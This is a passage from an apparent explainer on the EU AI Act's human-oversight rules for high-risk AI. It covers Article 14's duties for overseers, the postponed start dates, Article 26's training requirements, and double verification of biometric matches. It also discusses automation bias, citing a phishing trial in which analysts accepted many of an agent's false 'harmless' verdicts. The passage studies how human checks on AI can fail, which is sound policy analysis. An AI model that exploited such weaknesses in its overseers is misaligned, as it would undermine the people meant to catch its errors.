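The EU's AI Act turns some of these concerns into law. Article 14 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Their developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
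- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely

The Act originally set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of certain regulated products, such as lifts.

An ordinary chatbot is not usually high-risk under the Act, so Article 14 would probably not have covered OpenAI's decision in 2025. Article 26 would still have been relevant, because it requires organisations that use a high-risk system to give its overseers the necessary competence, training and authority. The OpenAI employees who reportedly wanted to call the police may have had the competence and training, but they could not make the referral themselves.

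Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement by itself. Bono told the analysts in the phishing trial how often the agent was wrong, and they still accepted many of its false "harmless" verdicts. Article 14 sets no minimum accuracy for overseers and does not require anyone to test them with known errors. A company could teach its reviewers about automation bias and still not know how many mistakes they catch.

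Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Separate verification is important because two confirmations may be worth little more than one if the second person sees that the first has already confirmed the match.
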